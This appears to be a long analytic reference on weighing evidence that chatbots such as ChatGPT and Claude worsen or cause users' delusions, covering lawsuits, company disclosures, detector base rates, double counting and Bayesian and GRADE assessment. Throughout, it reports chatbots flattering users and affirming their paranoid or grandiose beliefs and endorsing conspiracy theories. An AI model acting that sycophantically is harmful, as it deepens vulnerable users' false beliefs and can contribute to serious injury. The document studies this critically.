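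The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected since the late 1980s that this fraction is not the probability of causation, because it counts only extra cases, and an exposure can also harm people who would have fallen ill anyway. Suppose Wren causes 30 extra delusions among its million users and also makes the other 300 begin months earlier or become more severe. Wren has harmed all 330 people, but the risk ratio is still 1.1 and the formula gives 9%. A count of cases over a year would be the same if Wren had harmed only 30. So even when the risk ratio is accurate, the fraction is only a minimum for the share of cases that the exposure caused.

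The average may also be wrong for a particular plaintiff. Suppose that all 30 extra cases occur among 50,000 people who use Wren for several hours a night. Of these users, 45 develop a delusion, compared with the 15 who would have without Wren. Their risk ratio is 3, and the fraction for them is 67%, while for everyone else it is zero. A heavy user who relied on the overall figure of 9% would lose, and a light user who cited the heavy users' figure could win without having been harmed by Wren.

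Defenders of the rule can reply that courts need some way to turn group evidence into a decision, and that a plaintiff with no other evidence should have to show more than a small increase in risk. This is reasonable as long as the rule remains a default. The Bendectin court accepted that a ratio below 2 could be enough when combined with individual evidence that made other causes less likely. For a chatbot plaintiff, such evidence might include a detailed chat log, a record of normal sleep and a negative drug test.

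For now, neither side in the delusion cases can use the rule properly, because nobody has a credible risk ratio for ChatGPT and delusions.

### What lawsuits are worth as a source

Plaintiffs' lawyers usually get paid only if they win, so they look for clients with severe injuries, surviving chat logs and few obvious alternative causes. A person who became mildly deluded, deleted the chats and recovered at home is unlikely to attract a lawyer. This selection can make the evidence in an individual suit better than average, because a case with a complete log and no drug use is more informative. It also makes the suits a poor guide to what usually happens to users.

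GRADE reviewers would rate the complaints, like a case series, as very low-certainty evidence of a population effect. A complaint is in some ways weaker than a published case report, because no clinician has to vouch for it. Its main strength is that an opponent with the full record has a strong incentive to find mistakes in it. An allegation that survives discovery and cross-examination therefore deserves more weight than a newly filed one.

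Internal documents from discovery can be stronger evidence than all the complaints together. If OpenAI staff had compared users of two model versions and found more signs of psychosis with one, the finding would bear directly on the population effect, and outsiders might never learn of it without a lawsuit. But lawyers may quote one alarmed engineer from a long discussion in which colleagues showed the alarm was mistaken, so an analyst should look for the rest of the discussion before giving the quotation much weight.

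The number of suits can't show how often chatbots cause harm, partly because lawyers file in batches. Tech Justice Law's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) lists seven new suits against OpenAI and raises the prospect of a mass tort, in which many people sue over the same product. Bernard and Hendrix count 13 complaints over two days in October 2026, one of which concerns the collection of children's data rather than a mental injury. Publicity and favourable rulings can also bring in more plaintiffs even if the number of people harmed hasn't changed.

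One event can also produce several suits. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI for allegedly intensifying his paranoid delusions. The federal suit that a judge allowed to continue in April 2026 concerns the same two deaths. Anyone who counted the two suits as separate cases of AI-associated delusions would be counting the son twice.

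The most serious problem is the base rate. Suppose 300 in every million adults develop a delusion each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, as in the Wren example. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, that would be 240,000 people a year. If one in a thousand of them discussed the delusion with ChatGPT at length, lawyers could choose from 240 people with alarming transcripts, even if ChatGPT had never caused a delusion.

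A small number of suits doesn't show that a model is harmless. People may be too ill or ashamed to sue, or may not realise that a chatbot played a part. If Wren caused delusions in 30 people a year and one in ten of them sued, there would be three suits a year. If a well-known case then raised that share to half, there would be 15 suits a year for the same amount of harm.

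## What companies disclose about their own models

AI companies hold much of the evidence that plaintiffs' lawyers are trying to obtain, and they publish some of it voluntarily. The best-known example is OpenAI's post *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% show explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that a recent update to GPT-5 had reduced undesired replies by 65% to 80%.

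### How OpenAI produced its figures

OpenAI wrote guides describing signs of distress in a conversation, had clinicians review the guides, and used a system to flag conversations that show those signs. The 0.07% figure covers possible emergencies, so it may leave out people with a single, quiet delusion, which OpenAI treats as a less severe sign.

OpenAI was fairly open about the limits of its figures. It called the percentages initial estimates that could change materially, because these conversations are so rare that small differences in method have a large effect. It also warned that later figures might not be comparable. Some users show more than one kind of risk, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

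The 65% to 80% describes ChatGPT's replies. It is the estimated fall, in real conversations, in replies that did not fully comply with OpenAI's guides. The fall was 65% for psychosis, mania and related problems, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The post and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, also give two other measurements of the update. For psychosis, mania and related problems, the three results are far apart:

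| Measurement | Compared with | Fall in undesired replies |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from real conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 65% |
| Automated scores on over 1,000 difficult conversations | GPT-5 as of August 2025 | 90% |
| Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations | GPT-4o | 39% |

The 90% figure refers to a fall in the failure rate from 72.7% to 7.4%. It probably overstates the update's effect, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly. A model's replies vary between attempts, so some of those cases would have gone better on a second try without any update. OpenAI cautioned that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

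The 39% result is the only one that involves GPT-4o, and it is the smallest. It is also uncertain, because clinicians gave a reply the same verdict only 71% to 77% of the time, and they would have agreed half the time by tossing coins.

OpenAI gave no starting rate for real conversations. The 65% drop could be from 20% of replies to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

### Why none of the figures measures harm

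The 0.07% and 0.15% are the shares of users who seem unwell, whatever the reason. The newsletter Platformer converted the 0.15% into about 1.2 million people a week, which is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT made suicidal. Lower percentages wouldn't necessarily be better, because both would rise if ChatGPT became so helpful in a crisis that more people confided in it, and fall if it became so unpleasant that people in crisis went elsewhere. Without a comparison group, the percentages are very low-certainty evidence of a population effect.

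Undesired replies can become less common without any fall in harm, as in the example of Wren's update. OpenAI also decided which replies counted as undesired. A reply that "does not fully comply" could be slightly clumsy or could confirm a delusion, so the total could fall by 65% while the worst replies stayed as common as before.

OpenAI's later disclosures have similar gaps. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe replies improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gives no starting rate and no data on what happened to users, and the work does not cover delusions.

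In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers. Teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and under 2% talk to it for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about a typical teenager, but the concern about delusions is mostly about the few who have these long conversations. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), adds that nearly half of teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break stopped within five minutes. Some of them would have stopped then anyway, and OpenAI could find out how many by withholding the reminder from a few users at random.

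### How rarity distorts detection

The 0.07% figure could be far off even as an estimate of how many people are unwell. OpenAI acknowledged the reason in a footnote, comparing its system to a medical test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Such a test can be very accurate and still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

In an invented example, 0.02% of users are affected, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else.

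| Per million users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Truly affected | 200 | 160 |
| Not affected | 999,800 | 500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 660 |

The detector flags 0.066% of users, which is close to OpenAI's figure, but only about a quarter of those flagged are actually affected. A better detector could flag the same share of a population with four times as many affected users. If 0.08% of users were affected, and the detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.002% of the rest, it would flag 640 real cases and 20 false ones per million users, which is again 660 in total.

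A company can correct for this if it knows the detector's precision (the share of flags that are real) and its recall (the share of real cases that it catches):

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

In the first example, multiplying the flagged rate (0.066%) by precision (0.24) and dividing by recall (0.8) gives a true rate of 0.02%. OpenAI's post reports neither precision nor recall. Precision is fairly easy to estimate, because clinicians can read a random sample of flagged conversations. Recall is much harder to estimate. In the example, the detector misses only 40 people among the more than 999,000 it didn't flag, so clinicians would have to check about 25,000 unflagged users to find one missed case.

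False flags also distort trends. If the number of affected users halved, to 100 per million, the detector would flag 580 people instead of 660, a fall of only 12%. If the number of affected users stayed the same but an improved detector wrongly flagged 0.03% of unaffected users instead of 0.05%, the total would fall by 30%, which the company could report as a much bigger improvement.

Another problem is that heavy users are more likely to be flagged by mistake if one flagged message is enough to flag a user. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000. Each week, someone who sends 10 harmless messages has a 0.01% chance of being flagged, and someone who sends 500 has a 0.5% chance. A researcher who relied on these flags would find that apparent signs of psychosis rise steeply with use, even if heavy use were harmless.

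### Does Vanderbilt's rate agree with OpenAI's?

Bergson and colleagues are wrong to say that their 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's evidence, because OpenAI's rate is more than five times as high and the two rates measure different things.

| | Vanderbilt | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People counted | Patients whose notes described chatbot use that made psychosis worse | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause |
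| Out of | Patients in mental health care, including those who never used a chatbot | Everyone who used ChatGPT that week |
| Period | More than three years | One week |

The difference in period alone could create a very large gap between the two rates. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs in any given week and each episode lasts four weeks. Then 0.0175% of users start an episode each week. Over the 176 weeks of Vanderbilt's records, about 3% would have an episode, more than 200 times Vanderbilt's rate. Both teams could still have counted correctly. If both had arrived at 0.07%, the match would have been a coincidence and would not have made either figure more credible.

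Bergson and colleagues also quoted OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is closer to 0.013%, but it can't confirm that figure, which is a share of patients rather than messages.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a similar-looking figure. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them. This figure counts conversations based on Claude's replies, such as confirming a delusion or making up information, so a user could be well in a conversation that was counted or severely ill in one that Claude handled perfectly.

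In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues also found signs that users had taken on distorted beliefs, such as acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. This is closer to harm than anything in OpenAI's post, although the users might have acted on the same beliefs without Claude. Sharma and colleagues expect the true rate to be higher, because people often don't come back to report what they did. But their classifier could also have inflated the rate by flagging conversations wrongly. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but that measure would treat "severe" and "moderate" as a good match.

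### Access, motive and bias

Under ICD 203, analysts should consider what a source can know and why it might mislead. OpenAI has excellent access to its users' conversations but usually can't see their diagnoses, their drug use or what happens after they close the app. That access is also of little use if the company isn't looking for the harm in question. While ChatGPT was having disturbing conversations with users, OpenAI's investigators were searching for problems such as fraud and foreign influence campaigns, not psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. If OpenAI had announced at the time that it had found no evidence of widespread distress, the announcement would have been true but almost useless as evidence.

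OpenAI also had reasons to present its findings favourably. Two weeks before the October post, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, criticised Altman for offering little evidence in an essay reprinted as DT Next's *Moral hazard*. Lawsuits against the company are another reason, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) combines news of its safety work with a statement about those cases.

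The most likely bias is in what a company chooses to publish. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes Adler's warning that AI companies are more inclined to release material that reflects well on them. Adler also objected that the October post had no earlier figures to show whether anything had improved, and asked for regular reports, perhaps quarterly. Fixed dates and definitions would stop a company from publishing only when the results were good. Adler's claims need the same scrutiny, since Adler knows how OpenAI works but left in late 2024, before the events in dispute, and has become a public critic.

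### Admissions and reassurance

In October 2025 Altman said that GPT-4o "was causing some users harm", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. This looks like an admission against interest, a statement that damages the person or company making it. Such admissions usually deserve more weight than reassurance, as they do in a lawsuit.

A company's admission that its model causes harm can be much stronger evidence than its claim that the model is safe. Suppose, hypothetically, that a company calls its model safe 95% of the time when it is safe and 80% of the time when it isn't. An analyst who thought the model had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that only to 54% after hearing the claim. If the company admits harm 20% of the time when its model is harmful and 2% of the time when it isn't, an admission should raise the analyst's estimate of the chance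 of harm from 50% to 91%.

Altman's remark deserves less weight than this. Even if he was sincere, he could be wrong, because he could not observe what would have happened to those users without GPT-4o. By "harm" he may have meant emotional dependence, not delusions. The remark also may not have been against OpenAI's interest. The company had already tried to replace GPT-4o with GPT-5, and criticising the old model made the new one look better. Similarly, OpenAI's admission that the August version of GPT-5 failed 73% of a difficult test made the October version look impressive.

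Private statements are less likely to be public relations, but they often reach outsiders second-hand. According to a Wall Street Journal report repeated by The Decoder, OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain. OpenAI's public announcement (2026) attributed the model's retirement to improvements in newer models and to low use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT-4o each day, and did not mention harm. Such an omission isn't good evidence of safety, because a company that is being sued has a strong reason to avoid the subject.

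Anthropic made a more useful admission in December 2025, when it reported that newer Claude models corrected course appropriately only 10% to 37% of the time after taking over older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic. The company gained little by publishing this, so an analyst can reasonably believe it. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations where users wanted advice about their lives, but in 38% of those about spirituality. The higher rate for spirituality is worrying because spiritual missions are a recurring theme in AI-associated delusions. However, both results describe Claude's replies and don't show whether users were harmed.

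A company can offer honest reassurance based on a weak argument. In a study of emotional conversations, Anthropic found that users typically became more positive as they talked, and took this to suggest that Claude doesn't reinforce negative patterns. But someone who is becoming manic, or whom a chatbot has just told he is a prophet, may also become more positive.

### Posts, system cards and outside tests

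Companies have the most freedom over what they disclose in voluntary posts. They have less in a system card, a document that reports a model's test results, because readers of earlier cards would notice a missing test. For example, OpenAI's addendum reports that the October update did slightly worse than its predecessor on extremism and gave false answers to 52% of a set of factual questions, up from 49%. Neither result is in the post. But the company still designs the tests in a system card, and in this case OpenAI's own AI models graded the replies.

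Lawyers, rather than the company, choose what to quote from documents obtained in discovery. Outside evaluators avoid selection by either group if they can choose their own questions, but they may be unable to settle a factual dispute without inside access.

A dispute over ChatGPT's safety alerts shows the problem. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested more than 4,000 prompts for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. The testers discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents, and no parent received an alert. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have ended before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. OpenAI's records should show when each link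 became active, so an evaluator with access to them could check. OpenAI also hasn't disclosed how long alerts take or how often they fail, as the institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out.

Access doesn't guarantee that a company will act on the results. The study that MIT ran with OpenAI led safety researchers to suggest that ChatGPT remind people in very long sessions to take a break. According to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some people at the company thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months. Their criticism was fair, but a reminder is a small change that OpenAI could have tested on its own users.

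### What a company could publish about cause

A company could learn far more from a randomised staged release, in which a random share of users gets an update before everyone else. One per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users is 8 million people, so a trial comparing two groups of that size would be much larger than any that researchers have run on chatbots.

In a trial of this size, even a poor detector can be useful, because false flags should be about equally common in both groups. Suppose an update reduces the number of users truly affected from 200 per million to 150. The detector that flagged 660 users per million would flag 5,280 of the 8 million people with the old version and 4,960 of the 8 million with the new one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 500 trials.

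The detector would mislead if the update changed what people write but not how ill they are. When the new version challenges a user's delusions, the user may stop mentioning them or move to another chatbot. So the company would need to measure delusions outside the chat, for example with a survey or medical records, and keep following people who leave. The results would show whether one version causes more delusions than the other, but not whether either is worse than using no chatbot. Delaying an update for some users is easier to defend than deliberately exposing people to a harmful model, but it becomes harder to defend once the company believes the old version is dangerous.

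The withdrawal of GPT-4o offers a comparison without a trial. OpenAI removed the model when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and after protests kept it available to paying users only, as Fortune (2026) recounts. OpenAI could compare how signs of psychosis changed in each group:

effect of losing GPT-4o = change among free users − change among paying users

If flags fell by 60 per million among free users and by 10 among paying users, the estimated effect would be 50 fewer flags per million. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as news coverage or a change to the detector. The estimate assumes that the groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. OpenAI would have to include every paying user, not just those who went back to GPT-4o, because the people most attached to that model probably chose to return. Many paying users would have moved to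 GPT-5 anyway, so the estimate would probably be too small.

The final withdrawal, on 13 February 2026, was also staggered. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, so removing it would hardly change the total number of ChatGPT users with symptoms. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have to follow the users who still chose GPT-4o. Losing a chatbot they loved could itself distress them, so a rise in their symptoms soon afterwards would not show that GPT-4o had been protecting them.

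The February announcement included no data on users' health. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study prompted by the withdrawal, scored 2,100 replies from GPT-4o and two later models and found no clear difference in empathy. It did not examine what happened to people who lost access to GPT-4o.

Linking people's chatbot use to what happens to them later would provide that information. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic acknowledged that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom users would have asked instead, and it proposed follow-up interviews. Companies already do some of the technical work this linking would require. ChatGPT can carry short notes about signs of suicide risk from one conversation to another, and OpenAI uses AI models to assess how bad replies appear to affect users across millions of conversations.

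The privacy objections are serious. A chat log joined to a psychiatric record would be among the most sensitive files anyone could hold about a person, and it could leak or end up in court. People who feared this might stop confiding in a chatbot or their doctor. Someone in a paranoid episode may be unable to give valid consent, and could find their fear of surveillance confirmed. But stronger privacy protection also limits research. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they could not follow a belief as it grew over several weeks.

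A company could meet most of these objections by asking for consent while people are well and never sharing what they wrote. For each person who agreed, it would send only the model version and hours of use to a hospital or statistics office, which would match this data to diagnoses and publish totals for each group. Without the text, researchers couldn't tell which replies caused harm, but they could still find out whether one version leads to more delusions than another. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the results might not apply to everyone. But if the company assigns versions at random after people have agreed, the refusals can't bias the comparison between versions.

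## Combining the evidence into one judgement

No AI company appears to have published linked data of that kind, so a regulator has to combine the weaker evidence that exists. The regulator first needs to know how many separate pieces of evidence there are, because the same person may appear in a complaint, a news story, a case report and an incident database.

### Counting each person once

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in August 2025, after months of conversations in which ChatGPT reportedly affirmed his paranoid beliefs. Gizmodo took the story from the Wall Street Journal, which had searched his social media history. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, covers the deaths in *ChatGPT Allegedly Reinforced Delusions Before Greenwich, Connecticut Murder-Suicide*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an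 association of mostly wealthy countries, has two entries on them in a similar catalogue: *ChatGPT Reinforces Paranoia Leading to Connecticut Murder-Suicide* (2025) and *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths Through Harmful Reinforcement* (2025), which adds a teenager's suicide.

Two lawsuits concern the same deaths, and the case also appears in the medical literature. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists a 56-year-old man whose persecutory delusions preceded a homicide-suicide, a description that matches Soelberg. Anyone who added up the news story, the database entries, the lawsuits and the clinical case would count the same case seven times.

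Abesadze and colleagues describe their material as 35 clinical cases, but it consists of 35 publications. One reports on the woman who tried to reach her dead brother, another covers 38 Danish patients, and a third is a 2005 experiment on relationships between people and computers. A fourth covers three autistic males, among them a 30-year-old and a 14-year-old, and the outcomes include repeated hospital stays for mania and a suicide. These details fit Jacob Irwin and Megan Garcia's son, so an analyst may already have counted both cases from their lawsuits.

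News coverage inflates the number of cases in the same way. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 articles about 36 cases. They linked each article to its case but counted outcomes by article, so their abstract reports suicide in 35 of 61 "cases". A death covered in five articles counts five times in that figure. Of the 45 articles with information on legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit, so the news and the lawsuits are often the same source. Only four of the 71 articles noted another possible explanation for the harm.

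Reviews also reuse cases. In *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) draw on media accounts, court documents and an earlier compilation of media cases. Original studies can overlap too. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the conversations of 19 users, and Mehta and colleagues appear to analyse the same conversations. The OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) records the first of these studies as a separate incident.

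### What an incident label is worth

According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the catalogue uses one OpenAI model to filter out irrelevant news events and another, GPT-4o, to classify which of the rest are incidents. OECD does not verify the news reports. It adds articles to an event for only four days and warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. A lawsuit filed months after a death can therefore produce a new entry.

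OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Calling an event an incident therefore implies causation, but a model can't be used to determine from a news article what would have happened without the chatbot. OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* refers to "direct harms" based on an article about users who got worse and lawsuits *alleging* wrongful death. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025) similarly treats patient cases and legal complaints as documented harm.

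The labels aren't consistent even for a single event. In the first Soelberg entry, the explanation attached to one article is that ChatGPT's use "directly led to" the deaths, while the explanation attached to another is that it "did not directly cause the harm". An incident database can help an analyst find cases and trace them to their original source, but the number of entries and their labels add no evidence of cause.

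### The cost of counting a report twice

Bayes' rule shows how much double counting can distort a judgement. It uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot worsened someone's delusions, which is odds of 1 to 4. A report with a likelihood ratio of 4 makes the odds even, which is a 50% chance.

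If the analyst then finds the same report in a newspaper and an incident database, and multiplies by four each time, the odds become 16 to 1, or 94%. The probability should stay at 50%, because the copies would exist whether or not the report was correct.

A source that builds on another can still add evidence. For example, a journalist might read a complaint and then interview the person's psychiatrist. The analyst should ask how much more likely the interview is if the claim is true than if it is false, given that the complaint already exists. If it is 1.5 times as likely, the probability that the claim is true rises from 50% to 60%.

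### When a second source adds something

Two pieces of evidence strengthen each other most when they could be wrong for different reasons. Suppose a search of hospital notes has an 80% chance of linking chatbots to worse delusions if the link is causal, and a 20% chance if it isn't, because people who are falling ill may turn to chatbots. If the probability of a causal link was 20% before the search, a positive result raises it to 50%.

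A search at a second hospital would again have an 80% chance of a positive result if the link is causal. But if reverse causation produced the first result, it would probably produce a second one too, say with a 70% chance. A second positive result would then raise the likelihood only to 53%. Reverse causation can't explain a positive result from a randomised comparison of two chatbot versions. If that comparison were four times as likely to be positive when the claim is true as when it is false, a positive result would raise the likelihood to 80%.

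The Danish and Vanderbilt searches are like the two hospitals. Their agreement makes it less likely that one hospital's habits or one team's ratings explain the result, but both could be wrong for the same reason. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* raises a similar problem with loneliness, which may lead people to seek out AI companionship before any chatbot has affected them.

Sources that share an author can also share that author's errors. Hamilton Morrin is an author of the survey of 185 reports, the case report on mania after drug use and the review by Augustin and colleagues. Morrin also settled disagreements between raters in the survey. One person's idea of what counts as an AI-associated delusion has therefore influenced several sources, though this is normal in a small field and no sign of bad faith.

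When harm requires several steps, its likelihood is the product of the likelihoods of each step, given the steps before it. Suppose there is a 99% likelihood that a chatbot gives a dangerous reply, 95% that the user then believes it and 60% that this then worsens a delusion. The likelihood of all three is 56%. More tests of chatbot replies might raise the 99% to 99.9%, but the combined likelihood would rise only to 57%.

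Much of the research concerns that first step, whether a model gives dangerous replies. Psychiatric News describes a test of the free version of ChatGPT in which the odds of a reply being rated less appropriate were 43 times higher for psychotic prompts than for control prompts. This effect is large, but it adds little to a conclusion about injury because it is already well established that models give dangerous replies.

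Mehta and colleagues provide some evidence on the later steps. They found that a statistical model in which users and chatbots influence each other fitted the data much better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. But with nearly 400,000 messages, even a weak influence would be easy to detect. A user's worsening mania could also produce some of the same pattern.

### Bradford Hill's nine considerations

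In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. He did not intend them as a test with a pass mark.

| Consideration | Question | Prolonged chatbot use and delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the association large? | Unknown |
| Consistency | Do different places and methods agree? | Partly met: several countries, but similar methods |
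| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one particular harm? | Not met: delusions have many causes |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Met in some cases, unclear in most |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with more harm? | Partly met: frequent users have more symptoms |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Met |
| Coherence | Does the claim fit what else is known? | Partly met: lost sleep and isolation are known risks, but nobody has shown a rise in psychosis |
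| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Not met |
| Analogy | Do similar exposures do similar harm? | Weakly met: people can take on the delusions of someone close to them |

The evidence for a gradient comes mainly from Buck and Maheux's *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (2026). They surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 with a questionnaire that screens for early signs of psychosis. Among people who used AI chatbots several times a day, 47% scored above the threshold for elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users.

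This is one of the few studies with a real comparison group, but it can't rule out reverse causation. The questionnaire also doesn't diagnose delusions, and people who had never used a chatbot scored about the same as those who had. Sessions longer than 30 minutes were not clearly more common in the high-risk group, which doesn't fit well with a theory that long conversations increase the risk.

Plausibility has better support. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become confident of a false belief if the chatbot tends to agree with them. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, presumably because the chatbot can still choose which truths to mention. The word "cause" in the title refers to an effect on simulated users.

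The analogy can also point the other way, since radio and television seem mostly to have changed what delusions were about.

Plausibility and analogy are the easiest considerations to meet, because almost any suspected harm has a believable explanation. An experiment or clear timing across many cases would better distinguish a causal effect from confounding and reverse causation, but the chatbot evidence has neither.

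### Three ways to combine the evidence

The main objection to using GRADE alone is that a rating of very low certainty gives a regulator no likelihood to act on. Defenders of GRADE can reply that a likelihood drawn from such poor evidence mostly reflects opinion, and that readers may mistake it for a finding. That is a good reason to publish the rating next to the likelihood, but not to withhold the likelihood.

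Explicit Bayesian updating makes the opinion visible. An analyst picks a starting probability, groups the evidence that shares the same errors, and gives each group a likelihood ratio. Here is one set of guesses for the claim that prolonged use raises the rate of delusions:

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Case reports, hospital records, lawsuits and news | 2 |
| Tests of replies, chat logs and mathematical models | 1.5 |
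| Survey of young adults | 1.2 |
| Trials and company figures | 1 |

The cases get only a 2 because some would occur even if chatbots had no effect. Trials and company figures get a 1 because they would look much the same whether or not chatbots had an effect.

The ratios multiply to 3.6, which raises a starting probability of 30% to 61%. If the analyst instead treated case reports, hospital records, lawsuits and news as independent and gave each a ratio of 2, the result would be 93%.

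These numbers are guesses, but anyone who reaches a conclusion without writing down numbers has made similar guesses, and written ones can be tested. Changing the ratio for the reported cases from 1.2 to 5 would raise the result from 48% to 79%, so the answer depends heavily on how surprising those cases would be if chatbots were harmless. Two people who disagree about the conclusion can start by discussing that question.

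In structured expert judgement, several experts privately estimate a likelihood, exchange reasons and revise their estimates, and a facilitator averages the results. Some versions give more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers. Averaging helps when some experts guess too high and others too low, because their errors partly cancel. If three experts estimate 10, 40 and 100 extra cases per million and the truth is 45, their average of 50 is off by 5, while the individual estimates are off by about 32 on average.

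One objection to averaging expert estimates is that experts on chatbots and delusions have read the same few papers. If they all underestimate reverse causation, the average of their estimates will carry the same error. A facilitator can reduce this problem by including epidemiologists and drug-safety reviewers who have no stake in the debate, and by collecting the first estimates before anyone speaks. These steps show whether a conclusion depends on one person's judgement, though they don't supply missing data.

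A reviewer can combine the three methods by using GRADE to find defects in the evidence, Bayes' rule to avoid double counting, and a panel to check the guesses.

### The evidence in one table

The ratings below measure the certainty that talking with a chatbot of GPT-4o's generation for an hour or more a day increases delusions within twelve months, compared with little or no use.

| Evidence | What it shows | Main defect | GRADE certainty |
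|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Brief use has small effects on mood and social life | Did not measure delusions | Very low |
| Tests of chatbot replies | Widely used models can affirm delusions | No real users | Very low |
| Chat logs of 19 users | Chatbots endorsed delusions in 29% of their messages, users in 15% of theirs | No comparison with users who stayed well | Very low |
| Case reports | Some patients received and believed dangerous replies | Other possible causes | Very low |
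| Hospital records | Clinicians linked chatbot use to worse symptoms | Reverse causation | Very low |
| Survey of young adults | Frequent users have more early signs of psychosis | Reverse causation | Very low |
| Survey of people reporting harm | Raters found delusions in 102 of 185 reports | Self-selected and unverified | Very low |
| Lawsuits | Dated messages and detailed allegations | Lawyers choose the cases | Very low |
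| Company figures | Some users show possible signs of psychosis | No comparison with non-users | Very low |
| News and incident databases | Where to look for cases | Repeat other sources | Not separate evidence |

The evidence as a whole also rates very low. More studies of the same kinds would not raise the rating, because they would have the same defects. But the rating applies only to the population effect.

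### Three judgements

These are this reference's own judgements, and no study or agency should be held responsible for them. They concern chatbots of GPT-4o's generation.

| Claim | Likelihood | Basis | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonged use worsens delusions in some people who already have them. | Very likely (80–95%) | Confidence is moderate, because clinicians in two countries describe this and chat logs show how it could happen, but no case rules out every other cause. | The likelihood would fall if patients deteriorated just as often with a model that never affirmed delusions. |
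| Prolonged use brings on delusions in some people who would otherwise have had none within the next year. | Likely (55–80%) | Confidence is low, because only a few cases lack an obvious alternative cause. | The likelihood would rise if previously healthy people relapsed on returning to a chatbot while sleeping normally and taking no drugs. It would fall if most of them later became ill again without one. |
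| Prolonged use raises the overall rate of new or clearly worse delusions. | Likely (55–80%) | Confidence is low, because no study has compared the rate in heavy users with the rate in similar people who use chatbots little. | A large randomised comparison of heavy and light use could move the likelihood a long way in either direction. |

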